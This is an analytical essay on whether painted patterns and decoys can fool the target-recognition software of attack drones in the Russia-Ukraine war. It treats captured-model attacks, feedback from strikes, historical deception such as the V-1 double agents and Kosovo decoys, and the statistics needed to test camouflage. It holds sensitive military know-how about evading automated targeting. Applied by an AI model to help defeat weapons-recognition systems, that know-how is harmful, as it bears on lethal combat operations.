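A Japanese Zero fighter crash-landed almost intact on Akutan Island in Alaska in June 1942. The US Navy repaired it and flew it that autumn. Test pilots found that it rolled slowly at high speed and that its engine cut out when the pilot pushed the nose down sharply. American pilots could use both weaknesses in combat.

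These cases support the idea that captured equipment can lead to countermeasures, but they are less encouraging for someone attacking a neural network, which is easier to change. Japan couldn't redesign the wings and engine of every Zero overnight, and Germany had thousands of radars to modify. The owner of a neural network can load new parameters onto every new drone as it leaves the workshop.

### Why one captured model may not be enough

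**Damage.** Most attack drones carry explosives and are supposed to destroy themselves. But Russia has launched so many that the attacker can afford to fail often. In May 2025 Beskrestnov estimated that Russia was flying 30 to 50 V2Us a day. Suppose that it flies 40, and that each has a small, independent chance q of reaching Ukrainian investigators with readable storage. After n flights, the chance that they have at least one is

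1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Chance per drone (q) | After a week | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 94% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 24% | 70% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 11% |

A self-destruct charge would have to work almost every time to keep the model out of enemy hands for a month. A less reliable charge could be enough for a cruise missile like the S-71M if Russia fires only a few.

**Encryption and tamper protection.** The formula assumes that drones fail independently, which is reasonable when an operator forgets to arm a fuse but not for encryption. If Russia encrypts the storage properly on every drone, a thousand intact wrecks may be as unreadable as one, while a design mistake may make every wreck readable. The chip from Zaporizhzhia had no encryption, but Russia has known since August 2026 at the latest that Ukraine can read it.

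Encryption also has a weakness in a drone that flies without an operator, because its computer has to decrypt the model to use it and no one is there to enter a password. An attacker who can't read the parameters might therefore still be able to run an intact drone and observe what it locks onto. This would be closer to a label-only attack than a white-box one, and much slower than running a copy on ordinary computers.

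A model can depend on information that its owner loads before each flight. The drone that hit Zaporizhzhia, for example, had been given a route and a particular petrol station to find. If an attacker tests a captured weapon without such data, its software may behave differently than it would in combat.

In some systems, the important model isn't aboard the weapon. Bondar describes how the Lancet, a Russian attack drone, relies on other equipment to find its targets. A reconnaissance drone finds the target, a ground station selects it, and the Lancet receives coordinates and a picture. Investigators who dismantle a Lancet therefore wouldn't necessarily find the model that spotted the target. Russia would face the same problem with Ukraine's Avengers, which searches video streams for Russian equipment.

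Bondar also describes a possible way around this. A Lancet operator said in an interview that he could switch on an AI feature called "Ira" during the final approach. Bondar connects it with IRRA, software that the manufacturer, ZALA Aero, sells for civilian jobs such as inspecting pipelines and spotting fires. If the two share an architecture, an attacker could study the civilian product instead of a wreck. But the link rests largely on the similar names, and the military version would surely have different training data.

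The V2U comes in several versions. There are electric and petrol models, and one that carries extra batteries instead of a warhead and lands by parachute. Early examples had a modem that later ones lack. An ordinary Molniya and the kind found in Zaporizhzhia share an airframe but need very different software. An army that tested its paint on one version could be badly wrong to expect protection from all of them.

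Drones of the same type might even carry different models if many units retrained their own. The Russian company Kronshtadt offers a system for this, Mushtra-E, which retrains recognition models on the user's own drone footage and has editions for airbases and for units in the field. Bondar found no public confirmation that Kronshtadt's AI software is in operational use, and by August 2025 observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy, so such variation is more a possible future problem than a present one.

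**Updates.** A captured model also goes out of date. Let m be the share of encounters in which the enemy drone carries exactly the captured version, w the success rate of the attacker's pattern against that version, and t its success rate against other versions. The expected success rate is

mw + (1 − m)t.

Suppose w is 90%, t is 50%, and the attacker recovers each new version the day it first appears but needs three weeks to study it and repaint its trucks. These figures are invented, and the recovery time favors the attacker.

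| How often the owner updates the model | Share of encounters with the captured version | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 0% | 50% |
| Every 30 days | 30% | 62% |
| Every six months | 88% | 85% |

If the model is updated weekly, the attacker never faces the exact version it has studied. It still has some advantage, because developers usually improve a model by training it further, so the new version is closely related to the old one. The transfer studies found that perturbations transfer most easily between related networks. So t would probably be higher with last month's captured model than with a public detector, although nobody has published a measurement for a military model.

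How quickly Russia updates its models is unknown. Removing the V2U's modem made the drone harder to jam but may have slowed its developers down, because the drone can't send footage home and they have to get new training pictures elsewhere. Ukrainian investigators could measure the pace by comparing the parameters from wrecks recovered in different months. If the parameters are identical, a pattern designed against the older drone should still work against the newer one.

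### Has anyone used a captured model to design a countermeasure?

None of these accounts describes anyone designing or testing a pattern, decoy or disguise on captured software. The closest are the Zaporizhzhia investigation, in which Ukrainian officials apparently had the necessary files, and Kuzyakin's statement that Russian engineers ran a Hornet. The lack of reports is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since a side that had found such a weakness would want to keep it secret so it could go on using it.

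Three kinds of evidence would do much to answer this question. The most basic is a demonstration that a recovered model runs, with its outputs on ordinary photographs, including pictures it gets wrong. The second is a test of a pattern developed on one captured drone against another that was recovered later and played no part in the design, alongside arbitrary paint of the same size and contrast. If the designed pattern did clearly better, testing on the captured drone would have given the attacker an advantage over crude paint. The third is a set of dates for the capture, the design and the model versions involved, since without them a success could be due to an outdated drone.

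Russia may already be able to run part of this test. If Kuzyakin's engineers really have a Hornet that searches for trucks in simulation, they can show it footage of striped and unpainted trucks and count how often it finds each. They would have little reason to publish the result.

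## What an attacker can learn from strikes and misses

An army without a working copy of the enemy's model can still study its own losses. Every truck that is destroyed or returns on a busy supply route adds a data point, but whether a truck is hit depends on much more than how the model labeled it.

### How armies assess a strike

American doctrine divides battle damage assessment into three stages. Analysts first estimate the physical damage, such as whether a bridge has lost a span. They then estimate the functional damage, or whether the target can still do its job, since trucks may still be able to cross a damaged bridge. Finally, they estimate the effect on the larger system, such as the enemy's supply network. They work from imagery, intercepted signals and reports from people, and grade their confidence as possible, probable or confirmed. The Joint Targeting School's *Combat Assessment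 (CA) Course* (2026) is still based on CJCSI 3162, the instruction that sets out this method.

The side under attack can interfere with this work. After British bombers hit the German rocket research centre at Peenemünde in August 1943, the staff made extra craters in the sand, blew up lightly damaged buildings and painted black and white lines to imitate charred beams, so that reconnaissance photographs would show a ruin. They launched their next test rocket seven weeks after the raid.

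### Counting tanks in Kosovo

Even an honest assessment with good access to the sites can fail to establish a simple count of targets hit. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslav forces in Kosovo for eleven weeks, and after the war its inspectors could visit the places that pilots said they had hit.

The Pentagon gave a first estimate in June 1999. NATO published lower figures in September, after a team of 200 worked around the clock for nine weeks (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*). In May 2000 Newsweek reported that a suppressed US Air Force study had found evidence for only 58 of 744 "confirmed" strikes (The Irish Times, *Report claims NATO lost war in Kosovo*). Later that month a British defence minister told Parliament how many wrecks NATO had found on the ground (Hansard, 2000).

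| | Pentagon estimate, June 1999 | NATO count of successful strikes, September 1999 | Destroyed vehicles found on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks and self-propelled guns | 120 | 93 | 26 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 220 | 153 | 12 (18 in Newsweek) |
| Artillery and mortars | 450 | 389 | 20 in Newsweek |

The columns measure different things. NATO counted a strike as successful if at least two sources supported it, one of which could be the pilot's own report, even if the vehicle was only damaged. Accounts also differ on NATO's wartime claim, which The Independent puts at 110 tanks and CBS News at 100.

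The Independent also breaks down the 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. Inspectors found 26 wrecks. Several sources supported another 67 reports. Of the rest, 19 were duplicates, 9 were strikes on decoys and 60 were impossible to confirm. Air & Space Forces Magazine writes that another 60 tanks were "probably" struck, apparently the same 60. NATO hit between 26 and about 150 of these vehicles, depending on how one treats the uncertain cases.

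Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) denies that anyone suppressed a report, and says Newsweek had a working draft of one part of the study. The magazine belongs to an association that supports the US Air Force, so it is not a neutral source. The main dispute is over the missing wrecks. NATO's chief assessor, General John Corley, argued that Yugoslav crews quickly removed damaged vehicles. But one team of inspectors found no drag marks, and Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations listed 1,025 tanks in 1999 and 1,016 a year later. Those are Yugoslavia's own figures and could include tanks awaiting repair. The wrecks are probably the better guide to what NATO destroyed, but the September figures may still be roughly right about what it hit.

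The Yugoslav army got feedback from strikes because it could count its tanks every evening and knew which of its decoys had drawn bombs. A NATO pilot writing for NDU Press (2019) saw the decoys multiply as the war went on. An army that could see its decoys working would probably build more, but this one also had more time to build them. The decoys fooled aircrews, so they are evidence about feedback, not about whether decoys fool neural networks.

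### Each side has half of the information

In a drone war, the model owner usually carries out battle damage assessment. Ukrainian analysts have the drone's video until shortly before impact, sometimes footage from a second drone, and possibly a record of what the software marked. The army whose truck was targeted knows what happened to the truck but not how the software identified it.

The attacker can't learn from any of the three stages whether the paint worked, because the method starts with the target after the explosion and paint has its effect before the drone commits to a strike. Finding out requires comparing the model's label with the truck, which only the model owner can easily do. An engineer who reviews old video and notices striped trucks with no marker on them learns that the paint works, and can start retraining the model before anyone in the truck's army knows.

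### Feedback depends on the use

How much the attacker can learn without the label depends on what it is trying to do.

| Use | If the attack works | If it fails | How easily the attacker can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | The enemy spends a weapon on it | Nothing happens | Easily, once a strike comes |
| Painted truck | The truck survives | The truck usually survives anyway | With difficulty |
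| Object hidden from surveillance | Nothing happens | Often nothing happens for days | Hardly at all before a strike |
| Drone evading an air-defence classifier | The drone gets through | The defences may shoot it down | Fairly easily, by comparison with other drones |

A strike on a decoy gives the clearest result because weapons rarely hit a plywood tank by accident, but the attacker doesn't learn whether the decoy fooled the software, the operator or both. An unstruck decoy is as hard to interpret as an unstruck truck, since the enemy may have recognised the decoy as a fake or never flown past it.

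Germany used both decoys and hidden sites in its campaign with the V-1, a pilotless flying bomb that it launched at London from June 1944. Allied bombers had wrecked most of the original launching sites in France, known as ski sites. The Germans pretended to repair them while they built simpler, camouflaged sites elsewhere. *The Flying Bomb*, a chapter of the British official history, records that Allied planners still had some ski sites on their target list on 27 June. Germans who watched bombs fall on the old sites could be fairly sure that the Allies still took them seriously.

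The Germans got no such signal about the camouflage on their new sites. On 15 and 16 June they fired from 55 new sites on both sides of the River Somme. By 18 June the Allies had found 44 new sites north of the Somme and none between the Somme and the Seine. But in the first days of the campaign the Allies sent only a few intruder aircraft to the launching sites. Their heavy bombers went to four supposed supply depots, which the Germans weren't using. So a site commander north of the Somme whose camouflage had failed had the same quiet few days as one south of it whose camouflage had worked.

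An attacker who sends a drone past an air-defence classifier learns within hours whether it got through. If the air defence uses radar, the drone may also be able to record whether the radar tracked it. But a drone can be lost for reasons other than the classifier. Of the 244 V-1s that the Germans launched at London on 15 and 16 June, 45 crashed soon after leaving the ramp. Guns and fighters brought down 33 bombs over the same period. From the launch site, the Germans could not have told a bomb that failed over the Channel from one that a gunner hit over Kent.

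### Why a truck came home

A software-led strike on a truck requires several things to happen in turn. Let d be the chance that a drone searches the road while the truck is on it, v the chance that the camera can see the truck, m the chance that the model flags it, h the chance that the operator approves the strike, and g the chance that the drone then gets through any jamming and hits. If each chance assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the truck's risk on one trip is

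P = d × v × m × h × g.

Paint is supposed to reduce m. Suppose m is 70%, which is roughly the share of equipment that Ukraine's Avengers system finds, and use invented values for the rest: 10% for d, 80% for v, 60% for h and 50% for g. The truck's risk is then 1.7% per trip, and paint that halves m cuts it to 0.8%. The truck would return from more than 98% of its trips either way, so its driver would not notice the difference.

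Halving any other factor has the same effect. If the paint does nothing, but Ukraine moves half of its drones to another road in the week the army paints stripes on its trucks, losses will halve and the army will credit the paint. This is confounding, in which something else that affects the result changes along with the thing under study.

The attacker can check some of the rival explanations and not others.

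| Why the truck came home | Can its army check? |
|---|---|
| No drone was nearby | Partly, with drone detectors and reports from other drivers |
| Fog, dust or darkness hid it | Mostly, from weather records |
| Jamming cut the drone's link or upset its navigation | Partly; the army knows when its own jammers were on |
| The drone attacked and missed | Usually, from a crater or debris near the road |
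| The operator preferred another target | No |
| The software overlooked the truck for an ordinary reason | No |
| The paint fooled the software | No |

Even if the army rules out everything it can check, three explanations remain that someone in the truck's cab could not tell apart.

An attacker could better test whether paint protects its trucks by sending painted and plain trucks along the same road at the same time, so that both face the same weather, jamming and drones. It would have to assign the paint at random. If crews choose for themselves, those who repaint their trucks may also be more likely to drive at night and keep their distance from other vehicles, so their trucks would survive more often even if the paint were useless.

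An operator can also cause a hit, so the clearest evidence that a pattern doesn't work would come from a drone without an antenna, like those Ukraine recovered in Zaporizhzhia. An operator can't choose such a drone's target during the flight, so if it dives at a moving striped truck, the paint has failed against its software at least once.

### Reports from the drivers who return

Survivorship bias, which arises when the evidence comes only from the cases that survived, makes this worse. Suppose that 50 striped trucks each meet a drone, the paint has no effect, and the drones destroy 20 of the trucks. The other 30 crews can all truthfully report that a drone flew over and left them alone. An officer who asks the drivers about the paint will hear 30 stories in its favour and perhaps none against.

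The army knows that it lost 20 trucks, but it doesn't know what destroyed each one, which may have been a mine or a shell. The bias disappears only if someone counts every painted truck that set out and compares the share of them that was lost with the share of plain trucks lost on the same roads.

People also see patterns in results that chance alone can produce. Londoners often said in 1944 that V-1s fell in clusters. Clarke, in *An Application of the Poisson Distribution*, tested this after the war. Clarke, an actuary, divided 144 square kilometres of south London into 576 equal squares and counted 537 hits. That is an average of m = 0.93 hits per square, and if the bombs fell at random, the expected number of squares with k hits is

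576 × e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!.

The Poisson formula predicts 227 squares without a hit and about nine with four or more, and the actual counts were 229 and eight. *The flying bomb and the actuary* (Shaw and Shaw, 2019) describes how the hits followed this distribution. Some squares took four bombs, but chance was enough to explain these clusters. It may also explain why a few striped trucks get through on a bad road.

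### What a jammer can observe

Electronic warfare crews have faced a similar problem for decades. They jam enemy radars to make them err, but they can't see the enemy's screens. A radar finds aircraft by sending out radio pulses and listening for echoes, so an aircraft can detect the pulses. When the radar is searching, it sweeps past the aircraft at intervals, and when it is tracking the aircraft, it returns much more often. If the radar stops tracking soon after the jamming starts, the jamming has probably worked.

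DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has tried to automate this judgement. It set up the Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme because aircraft had to recognise a radar before they could choose a preprogrammed way to jam it, and newer digital radars can change their signals. The programme's software is meant to pick out an unknown radar, work out what threat it poses, generate a countermeasure and then assess the result from "over-the-air observable threat behaviors". DARPA's BLADE programme, now complete, applied the idea to enemy radio communications. DARPA calls the last step battle damage assessment. DARPA is describing the programmes' goals here, so this is evidence that engineers consider the method feasible, but not that it works reliably.

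A patent, *Realtime electronic countermeasure assessment*, gives more detail on what the jammer should look for. A weapon under the radar's control may go astray, or the radar's waveform, the shape and timing of its pulses, may change. If the waveform keeps changing, the radar may be trying one remedy after another without success. If it returns to its earlier form, the jamming may have disrupted the radar. These are still inferences, and a radar crew could presumably change its signals for other reasons or to deceive the jammer.

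The jammer's second advantage over paint is that its crew can turn it off. They can jam for ten seconds, stop for ten and start again, and watch whether the radar reacts each time, so they can compare the same radar in the same weather with and without jamming. Paint doesn't allow this comparison because a crew can't remove a truck's stripes and put them back while a drone is overhead.

The drone's camera collects reflected sunlight or heat from the truck and sends nothing towards it, so the crew can't detect when the camera is pointing at them or when the software's confidence falls. Other parts of the drone may give off signals, such as the V2U's laser rangefinder or the modem in early examples. With the right receivers, a crew might learn that a drone is near or is measuring its distance to something, but neither signal has a known connection with the software's label.

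The drone's flight path depends on the label. A drone that turns and dives has probably accepted the truck as a target, and one that flies on may not have. This resembles the patent's weapon that goes astray, but a truck crew sees such a response at most once or twice, at the end, and often after an operator has also made a decision.

### When the enemy controls the feedback

Germany's attempt to find out where its V-1s were landing shows what can happen when an army gets its feedback through the enemy. British defences had kept German reconnaissance aircraft away from London from mid-1941 to mid-1944. When photographs became available, cloud hid part of the city. So the Germans asked their agents in Britain, all of whom were working for MI5, the British security service.

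One of them was a Spaniard with the British code name Garbo. He couldn't simply lie, because the Germans would find out about hits on famous buildings, and some V-1s carried radio transmitters that gave away where they came down (telescoper.blog, *Doodlebug Summer*, 2014). Instead, he sent true reports, but only about bombs that had fallen north-west of London. MI5 was in effect creating survivorship bias on purpose, hoping the Germans would conclude that they were overshooting and shorten the range.

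*Did MI5 Make More Flying Bombs Land on Putney?* cites a slightly different version from the writer Ben Macintyre, in which the agents over-reported hits to the north and west and under-reported those to the south and east. The British also paired the place where one bomb fell with the time of another. These accounts could all be true of different agents or different weeks.

The Germans could check the agents' reports independently against the transmitters. Colonel Max Wachtel, who commanded the launching regiment, reportedly noticed that the two conflicted and decided that the transmitters must be faulty.

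*The Flying Bomb* records that 73 bombs reached Greater London by midnight on 16 June, and that more than two-thirds of them fell south of the Thames. This was almost certainly too early for any agent's report to have changed the aim. The bombs approached from the south-east, so those that fell short landed on that side. The damage in south London therefore doesn't show that the deception worked. At best, the deception stopped the Germans from correcting an error they were already making.

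By one estimate, the deception reduced the number of V-1s that hit the London region by about a quarter. The roughly 2,420 that did hit the region fell on average within 3.5 kilometres of the middle of the County of London, which suggests a smaller effect. But this average leaves out the bombs that fell short in the countryside, and a successful deception would have increased their number, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

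When Germany began firing the V-2 rocket in September 1944, the British had to adapt because the Germans could calculate when each rocket would land. The agents now reported real explosions in central London but gave the times of rockets that had fallen five to eight miles short. The Germans could match every report to a launch, which made the false reports more convincing.

The British had much better feedback than the Germans. They were trying to mislead the Germans and were decrypting their messages, so they could see which reports the Germans believed and adjust the next ones. A truck crew lacks this kind of feedback.

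### Footage and intercepted talk today

The Russian army's closest equivalent to an agent's report is the video that Ukrainian units publish. These clips mostly show hits, since few units would post a flight that found nothing. A Russian officer who watches them sees the striped trucks that burned, while one who talks to drivers hears from those whose trucks didn't. These biases run in opposite directions, but the officer can't assume they cancel out, because he doesn't know what share of strikes Ukraine publishes or what share of drivers noticed a drone.

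Some footage shows more than a hit or a miss. The video of the Lancet that veered into debris, for instance, also showed the drone locking on beforehand. A clip with the tracking marker still visible is almost the output of a query, because it shows what the software did with a particular vehicle from a particular angle. Whoever publishes the clip can crop the marker out. They can also choose clips to mislead, as MI5 did when it chose which bomb craters to report. If Ukrainian drones had been trained to target stripes, a few videos of drones apparently losing striped trucks could persuade Russia to paint stripes on more trucks. There is no public evidence that Ukraine has done this, but a careful Russian analyst would have to consider the possibility.

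Intercepted signals are harder to fake at scale. Many small piloted drones send unencrypted analogue video, and soldiers on both sides carry receivers that can display it. If the software draws its marker on the picture before the drone transmits it, a crew with a receiver could see whether the marker settles on their truck. This outcome feedback would let them distinguish the software's mistakes from the operator's choices. Intercepted talk between operators would reveal less about the software, although an operator who complained that the system keeps missing striped trucks would reveal a lot.

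Attackers will probably learn less from intercepted drone video and operator communications in the future. Encryption makes them unreadable, and a fully autonomous drone without an antenna sends no video and has no operator to overhear.

Nobody has published a case from Ukraine, or from the 2026 war with Iran, in which an army used strikes, footage or intercepts to establish that a pattern had fooled a model. The closest public example is Zaporizhzhia, where strikes on petrol stations matched the target types that investigators reported finding in a drone's code. Strikes are useful for learning what a model looks for, because each one marks an object that the drone or its operator chose. Objects that the software overlooks leave no such mark, but a crew painting a truck to evade the model needs to find those cases.

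## How many observations it takes to know whether an attack works

An army that records every trip by painted and plain trucks avoids the bias of asking only the drivers who return, but it still has to separate the effect of the paint from luck. Suppose drones hit plain trucks on 20% of trips and painted ones on 15%. These figures are invented, and 20% is high, but this difference would prevent 50 hits in every 1,000 trips. After 20 trips by each kind of truck, the army would expect four hits on plain trucks and three on painted ones. Yet about four times in ten, chance would leave the painted trucks with at least as many hits as the plain ones.

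### From a gap to a sample size

Statisticians start from the null hypothesis, here that the paint makes no difference, and ask how large a gap chance alone could produce. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* (Gan, 2025) describes the two errors they try to limit. A false positive means concluding that useless paint works, and researchers usually accept a 5% chance of this, called the significance level. A false negative means missing paint that works, for which they usually accept a 20% chance. The remaining 80% is the test's power, its chance of detecting a real effect.

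Let p₁ be the hit rate for plain trucks, p₂ the rate for painted ones and p̄ their average, 17.5%. Each group makes n trips. If the paint does nothing, the observed gap still varies around zero with a standard deviation of √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n). Chance alone takes it further than 1.96 standard deviations from zero only 5% of the time, so the army should believe in the paint only beyond that threshold. If the paint works, the observed gap varies around the true one, p₁ − p₂. It will clear the threshold 80% of the time if the true gap lies 0.842 standard deviations above it. Setting the true gap equal to the sum of these two distances and solving for n gives the formula in Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), *Statistical primer*:

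n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

With hit rates of 20% and 15%, this is (1.053 + 0.451)² / 0.05², or about 900 trips in each group. The army would see roughly 180 hits on plain trucks and 135 on painted ones before it could trust the difference.

A unit that can manage only 200 trips per group would detect the effect 26% of the time. If it found no effect, it would have learned little because, as Gan points out, failing to reject the null hypothesis could mean either that the treatment is useless or that the sample was too small.

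### Faulty reports

The calculation assumes that the army knows which trucks a drone hit. In practice it may put a drone strike down to a mine, or blame a drone for damage from a shell. Suppose its reports catch 80% of drone hits and wrongly blame drones on 10% of the other trips. If the true rate is p, the rate in the reports is

0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.7p.

The 20% rate for plain trucks becomes 24%, and the 15% rate for painted ones becomes 20.5%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.5, a factor of 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7, where 0.9 is the share of other trips that the reports get right. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the gap, so the smaller gap alone doubles it. The reported rates are also closer to 50%, which makes them noisier and brings the requirement to about 2,200 trips per group.

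Medical researchers have had the same problem with error rates close to these. Lee, Kross and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records*, used software to find out which of 2,512 hospital patients had discussed the goals of their care with a clinician. At one setting the software identified 82.5% of the patients who had and correctly ruled out 89.2% of those who hadn't. The smallest gap the trial could detect was 5.4 points with perfect records and 7.6 with this software. They chose instead to have people check every passage the software flagged, which removes false positives.

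An army could do something similar by sending someone to inspect each wreck that a report blames on a drone. If the inspections removed all the false blame but the reports still missed a fifth of the real hits, the army would need about 1,200 trips per group instead of 2,200. If the reports caught every real hit but the false blame remained, it would need about 1,500.

All of this assumes that the reports are equally unreliable for both kinds of truck. *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias* makes the same assumption for medical databases and says that researchers should justify it. That is hard to do here, because an officer who believes in the stripes may be slower to blame a drone when a striped truck burns. Suppose the paint does nothing, but the reports record 80% of hits on plain trucks and only 70% on painted ones. The reported hit rates are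 then 24% for plain trucks and 22% for painted ones. More data makes a false pass more likely, and with about 7,000 trips per group the useless paint would pass the test 80% of the time.

### Larger effects and rarer hits

The table shows how the required sample size changes with the strength of the paint. Throughout, plain trucks are hit on 20% of trips, and the faulty reports have the error rates used above.

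| Hit rate for painted trucks | Trips per group, perfect reports | Trips per group, faulty reports |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 6,000 | 14,300 |
| 15% | 900 | 2,200 |
| 10% | 200 | 520 |
| 5% | 75 | 220 |

An army would therefore notice within weeks if the paint nearly always worked, even with unreliable reports. If it is still unsure after several hundred trips, it can at least rule out a very strong effect.

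A lower risk per trip also raises the number of observations needed. In the previous section's example, paint cut a truck's risk from 1.7% to 0.8% per trip. Detecting that difference would take about 2,800 trips per group. If the reports also missed a fifth of hits and wrongly recorded a drone hit on 1% of the other trips, it would take about 7,000. When hits are rare, even a small rate of false reports produces almost as many reported hits as the drones do.

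There may be just enough hits on trucks for a test of this size. *Supplying Crimea is turning into a nightmare* (Axe, 2026) reports that Ukrainian drones hit Russian trucks 770 times in September 2026, up from 630 in August. The main example with faulty reports involves about 775 real hits across the two groups. The Russian army would therefore have to paint half of its fleet, include roughly every truck attacked in its busiest month, and have one office collect the reports.

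### Data that go stale

A trial also takes time, during which Ukraine can update its software. Suppose a unit sends out 20 painted and 20 plain trucks a day, and on day 30 Ukraine loads a model that ignores the paint.

| | Perfect reports | Faulty reports |
|---|---|---|
| Trips needed per group | 900 | 2,200 |
| Length of the trial | 45 days | 111 days |
| Power if the paint keeps working | 80% | 80% |
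| Power if it stops working on day 30 | 45% | 11% |

A positive result could be worse than no result in this case, because on day 45 the army would order stripes for the whole fleet based on an old model's misses. If vivid patterns stop working as quickly as the experts quoted by RFE/RL expect, an effect of 5 points may usually disappear before anyone can measure it, and only strong effects can be measured in time.

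Tactics change just as quickly. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drones now have Russian convoys riding out with four gun trucks* (2026), Russian trucks in the south travelled without armed escorts until May. By 11 June some convoys had gun trucks with them, and 71% of the trucks had disappeared from the M-14, the highway they had been using. The first pictures of striped trucks date from the end of May, so paint, escorts and new routes all arrived within weeks of each other. Attacks were also increasing, with ACLED counting 11 on trucks, fuel tankers and convoys in the southern corridor in March and 30 in April. An officer who compared losses before and after the painting would be measuring the combined effect of all these changes.

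Comparing painted and plain trucks side by side solves most of this, but it doesn't help with a model update, which changes the effect of the paint itself.

### Choosing a pattern while losing trucks

An army at war has to send trucks out every day in some pattern, normally without stopping to run a trial first, and it learns, if at all, from what happens to them. Partial monitoring is the mathematical theory of this kind of repeated choice when the chooser may not see its own losses.

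*Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) describes a game between a learner and an opponent. In each of T rounds, the learner picks an action i, here a paint pattern, while the opponent picks an outcome j, here how the drones and their software would respond to each pattern that day. Table L gives the learner's loss for every pair of action and outcome, and table H gives the signal the learner sees. The learner knows both tables in advance but finds out its loss only when the signal reveals it.

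Regret measures how well the learner did. It is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action, chosen with hindsight:

R = Σ L(iₜ, jₜ) − minᵢ Σ L(i, jₜ).

If an army lost 190 trucks while experimenting and would have lost 150 by using zebra stripes from the start, its regret is 40 trucks. Bartók and colleagues showed that in the worst case, the regret of the best possible method can grow in only one of four ways as T increases. *Cleaning up the neighborhood (2018)* later extended the classification to some unusual games their proof left out. The table omits constant factors, which differ from game to game.

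| Class of game | Regret grows like | After 1,000 rounds | After 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | √T | 32 | 100 |
| Hard | T^(2/3) | 100 | 464 |
| Hopeless | T | 1,000 | 10,000 |

A game is trivial if one action is best whatever the opponent does, so there is nothing to learn. For example, a game would be trivial if adding a cover always helped and had no drawbacks. As the army gains experience, the regret per trip falls towards zero in easy and hard games, but not in hopeless ones.

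An army that records which pattern each truck wore and whether the truck came back is playing an easy game. Bartók and colleagues call games in which the signal is the loss itself bandit games, after slot machines. The √T growth in extra hits over T trips comes from the same arithmetic as the sample size. Telling apart two patterns whose hit rates differ by a gap g takes about 1/g² trips. The army detects a large gap quickly, and a tiny gap adds few hits even if the army never notices it. The worst gap lies in between, at about 1/√T, where T trips are barely enough to detect it. Using the wrong pattern for all T trips then adds about T × 1/√T = √T hits.

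This army never has to know why a truck survived, only which pattern loses the fewest trucks.

An army that can learn only from special test runs is playing a hard game. Suppose ordinary trips produce no usable reports, but the army can send out a truck under close observation, exposing the vehicle and its observers only to gather information. This resembles what Bartók and colleagues call a revealing-action game. Each test run adds one unit of loss. After k test runs, the army's estimate is off by about 1/√k, which adds a loss of about T/√k over a campaign of T trips. The total, k + T/√k, is smallest when k is about (T/2)^(2/3), and the regret is then roughly 1.9 × T^(2/3). For a campaign of 1,000 trips, the best number of test runs is about 63. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback (2023)* notes that players give up much more to get information in hard games than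 in easy ones.

An army that sees nothing useful is playing a hopeless game. A commander who hides launchers from a surveillance model, for example, sees nothing happen with either of two patterns. An army that hears only from surviving drivers is nearly as badly off. If the better of two patterns saves 5 trucks per 100 trips, committing to one could lose 50 extra trucks over 1,000 trips. Using each pattern half the time caps the expected extra losses at 25. Both losses grow in proportion to the number of trips, but the second grows half as fast. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* lists as an open problem how to define regret so that it rewards such differences.

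With a complete ledger, the truck crew's army could move from the hopeless class to the easy one even without access to the enemy's model, provided the enemy behaves as the theory assumes.

### Where war breaks the assumptions

Bartók and colleagues consider two kinds of opponent, neither of which reacts to the learner's actions. One draws outcomes at random from a fixed distribution, and the other can choose any sequence of outcomes. The second allows for a model that changes every week, as long as the changes don't depend on the paint. Ukraine's changes probably do, because its developers can see the stripes and train on them. Regret is also a poor measure when the opponent reacts. If Ukraine learns every pattern within a month, even the best single pattern in hindsight isn't much good, so an army can have almost no regret while losing most of its trucks.

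If an army knew in advance that its reports recorded 80% of drone hits and wrongly recorded a hit on 10% of other trips, it could calculate the true hit rate by subtracting 0.1 from the reported rate and dividing the result by 0.7. However, few armies know their error rates.

**The actions and outcomes are finite.** An army can choose from a short list of patterns, but the space of possible patterns is continuous. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making (2023)* calls the classification of games with continuous actions an open question.

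**The growth rates assume a long campaign.** They apply as T becomes large, and over a few hundred trips the constants can matter more. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring (2019)* notes that earlier bounds for easy games contained a constant that could be arbitrarily large. An attacker who plays an easy game well might therefore do no better than in a hard one before the paint is out of date.

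The theory is still useful for identifying which kind of feedback is worth collecting, but it can't predict how many trucks an army will lose.

### Cheaper designs

The British Admiralty tried to judge dazzle paint from its loss records in 1918. Submarines had attacked dazzle ships on 1.47% of sailings and plain ships on 1.12%, but when torpedoes hit, 43% of the dazzle ships sank, compared with 54% of the plain ones. The dazzle ships also tended to be larger, with 38% of them over 5,000 tons, against 13% of the plain ships. The Admiralty could draw no clear conclusion. Random assignment would have evened out the sizes, but detecting a gap as small as the one in attack rates would still have taken about 16,000 sailings in each group.

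For trucks, the most useful refinement is to paint a random half of each convoy. Trucks in a convoy tend to share the same fate. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Strikes Russian Logistics Convoy as Escort Teams Scatter* describes a single attack that destroyed three trucks and two fuel tankers. If an army paints some convoys and leaves others plain, these five losses are closer to one observation than to five. The required sample grows by a factor of

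1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of trucks in a convoy and ρ measures how similar their fates are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten trucks and a ρ of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, and the 900 trips become about 3,350. If half of every convoy is painted, each convoy supplies its own comparison and the shared luck cancels out. The factor is then roughly 1 − ρ, and about 630 trips are enough.

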